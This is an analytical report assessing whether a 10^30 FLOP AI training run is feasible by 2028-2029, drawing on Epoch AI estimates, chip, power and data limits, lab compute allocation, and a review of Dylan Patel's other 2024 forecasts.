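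Epoch AI expected that links of 4,000 to 20,000 trillion bits a second would be achievable by 2030, enough to support runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The slowest links would not support a 10^30 FLOP run, but a lab could lay more fibre. Some of the work in Patel's total hardly needs fast links. A site that generates synthetic data or tests a model's answers can send back text, which is far less data than trillions of weights. Patel expected labs to give such jobs to their older chips.

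Labs already train in more than one place. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both used multiple clusters.

### The largest run so far

The highest published estimate of training compute for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The figure comes from Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database. A 10^30 FLOP run would be about 1,060 times as large. The record would have to grow more than 20-fold a year to reach that size by the end of 2028, or more than eightfold a year to reach it by the end of 2029.

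Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from GPT-6 Astra's level, a training run would reach 10^30 FLOP in early 2031. But growth has been slower lately. GPT-6 Astra used 47 times as much compute as GPT-4, which came out three and a half years earlier, so the increase was about threefold a year. The previous record holder listed by Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, and the record less than doubled over the next 14 months. At threefold a year, a run of 10^30 FLOP would not come until 2033.

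About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no figure for training compute, so a run larger than the record could already exist.

Patel's broader definition also makes his forecast easier to meet. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the database counts pre-training and fine-tuning. Patel's total also includes synthetic data and other work. If these additions took nine times as much compute as pre-training and fine-tuning, GPT-6 Astra would already be at nearly 10^28 FLOP, and fivefold annual growth would reach 10^30 in August 2029. Nobody has published such a total for a leading model, and multiplying the database figure by ten seems generous. Reaching 10^30 by that date would also require growth to return to fivefold a year.

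The next table compares these growth rates with Nesov's forecast, which covers pre-training only.

| Year | Fivefold growth, at year's end | Threefold growth, at year's end | Nesov, for that year's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | 7 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 4 × 10^28 | 1 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 |
| 2029 | 2 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^28 | 8 × 10^28 |
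| 2030 | 9 × 10^29 | 1 × 10^29 | 1 × 10^29 |
| 2031 | 5 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^29 | 2.2 × 10^29 |

Growth is likely to slow towards the end of the decade, because labs have expanded faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that share can't keep rising indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their capacity every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production, and keeping up fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year, starting from around $1 trillion.

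### Epoch AI's estimate of August 2024

Two months before the interview with Patel, Epoch AI had asked how large a training run could be in 2030 and concluded that 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible. That is a fifth of Patel's figure, with an extra year or two to get there. It looked at each possible limit separately:

| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
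| Power across many American sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Patel's number was within the range Epoch AI thought possible for every limit except two. It was too high for the power available at a single site, and lower than the range the delays allowed. Reaching it would still require favourable outcomes on power, chips and data at the same time. The middle estimate for chips was 9 × 10^29, slightly below Patel's number.

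Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents, and that if one lab could get a fifth of the world's supply, total production would have to reach about 100 million. At the present growth rate, cumulative sales will pass 100 million in 2027. A run of this size by 2030 therefore looks feasible, although Nesov expects pre-training to reach it only in 2031.

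Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the largest training cluster in 2030 will cost $200 billion in its middle scenario and $1 trillion in its most aggressive one. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion would buy 20 gigawatts of Rubins, which could do about 10^30 FLOP in nine months. For Patel's forecast to come true as a single training run, a lab would need the trillion-dollar cluster at least a year earlier than in that scenario.

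### How a lab divides its chips

Even a lab with that many chips would want most of them for other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users and the rest for research and development, which includes training.

Final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, take only a small part of the research half. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final runs made up 12 percent of this spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

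If OpenAI's share stayed at a tenth in 2025, final runs took about 5 percent of its computing that year. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that a lab could use up to 80 percent of its computing for training. The two figures don't quite contradict each other, since a lab can put most of its chips into one run for a few months. But it would have to turn away customers and stop most experiments to do so.

Nesov expects a leading lab to have about 17 gigawatts at the end of 2028 and 28 at the end of 2029. If 10 of those gigawatts power Blackwells, the rest power Rubins, and all the chips do 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation throughout 2029, they would do about 1.1 × 10^30 FLOP. The training run Patel forecasts would therefore take roughly all the computing a leading lab could do in 2029, with none left for customers or experiments. Five percent of that total is about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, somewhat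 below Nesov's forecast for that year.

Post-training and synthetic data generation use chips less efficiently than pre-training, which limits how much counting them helps a run reach 10^30 FLOP. Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, has the model write many answers, and writing depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. At 40 percent utilisation, 10^30 FLOP would take 15 gigawatts of Rubin chips running for a year. If half of the operations ran at 10 percent instead, it would take 39 gigawatts.

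According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's hardware capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

Serving customers also pays for the chips. Patel's 2026 figures for Anthropic imply about $15 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt. At that rate, taking 47 gigawatts away from customers for 120 days would cost a lab more than $230 billion in sales. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure at an annual rate of about $40 billion.

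### What a FLOP buys

A lab may also decide that it doesn't need such a large run. Each numbered GPT model used to take roughly 100 times as much computing as the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. OpenAI instead trained it with less computing than GPT-4.5, which had disappointed many people in February 2025.

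Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that new post-training methods let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run. Applying those methods at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and compute, and OpenAI's competitors were close behind. OpenAI went back to a larger run for GPT-6, as Epoch predicted.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. He also thought progress could speed up without much larger runs, as AI takes over more of the research into algorithms.

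That is less than a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and it includes post-training. But "most" allows for exceptions, and in a discussion that backslashN (2026) started in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more. He had guessed 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos 5.

Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model gets more from each FLOP, because the model has more weights to store knowledge in but performs no more operations. Nesov cites research in which a model that uses an eighth of its weights at a time learns as much as an ordinary model trained with three times the computing. A model that uses a thirtieth learns as much as an ordinary model trained with six times the computing. A lab that moved from an eighth to a thirtieth could therefore match a 10^30 FLOP run with about 5 × 10^29 FLOP.

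Such models need more training text, though, and text is running out. Nesov assumes that labs can find 200 trillion tokens of unique text. By his rule for the best balance between text and model size, a 10^30 FLOP pre-training run with the sparser design would need about 6,300 trillion, more than 30 times as many. The lab could repeat the text and make the model larger, but both would help less than new text. This is another reason to expect that most of the compute in any total near 10^30 would go to synthetic data and post-training, as Patel said.

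FLOP counts from different years also aren't quite comparable. Epoch AI's database doesn't adjust for number formats, so a lab could get closer to 10^30 by using numbers with fewer bits, as long as the model still learned well.

### The 2024 forecasts two years later

Patel made several other forecasts in the same part of the conversation. Most were more accurate, but those about OpenAI's fundraising and the price of renting chips were less so.

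| Forecast in October 2024 | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The largest cluster will have 300,000 to 500,000 GPUs in 2025, equal to about a million H100s | The largest had the equivalent of 500,000 to 550,000 H100s | About half the computing he expected |
| One site will reach a gigawatt in 2026 | Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts | Right |
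| Labs will train one model across several sites | GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used multiple clusters | Right |
| Fabs will become a limit in 2026 or 2027 | TSMC called its wafers the main bottleneck in January 2026 | Right |
| AI will take 60 to 80 percent of the newest nodes by 2028 | AI dominates demand for N3, but phones and AI share N2 | Open |
| A lab will use 10^30 FLOP on a model by 2028 or 2029 | The largest known run is 9.4 × 10^26 | Very unlikely |

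The 2025 clusters came closer to Patel's forecast in number of chips than in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier site in New Carlisle had the computing power of about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. The site uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips. By Nesov's figures, about one and a half of these match an H100, so the site had some 750,000 of them. Patel had assumed GPUs two or three times as fast as an H100.

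He was right about when the first gigawatt site would arrive, but wrongly expected it to be one of several that Microsoft was building for OpenAI. Colossus 2 soon overtook the actual first site and has about twice its computing power.

Patel's forecast about fabs was more impressive, because AI chips used only a small part of TSMC's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and most people were worried about packaging. Epoch AI had written two months earlier that wafers were unlikely to be the main limit in the near future. But Patel also said in the same conversation that data centres would hold back AI more than chips would in 2026, so he expected the shortage to move to chips a little later than it did.

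The forecast for AI's share of the newest nodes depends on which nodes count. Patel named N2, A16 and A14. TSMC designed A16 with AI chips in mind, so AI could easily take more than 80 percent of it. A14 will only start production in 2028, and phone makers usually buy most of a new node's early wafers. N2 will have by far the most capacity of the three. Apple and other phone makers will still need a lot of it in 2028, but if phone sales keep falling and AI companies keep asking for more wafers than TSMC can make, a share of 60 percent is quite possible.
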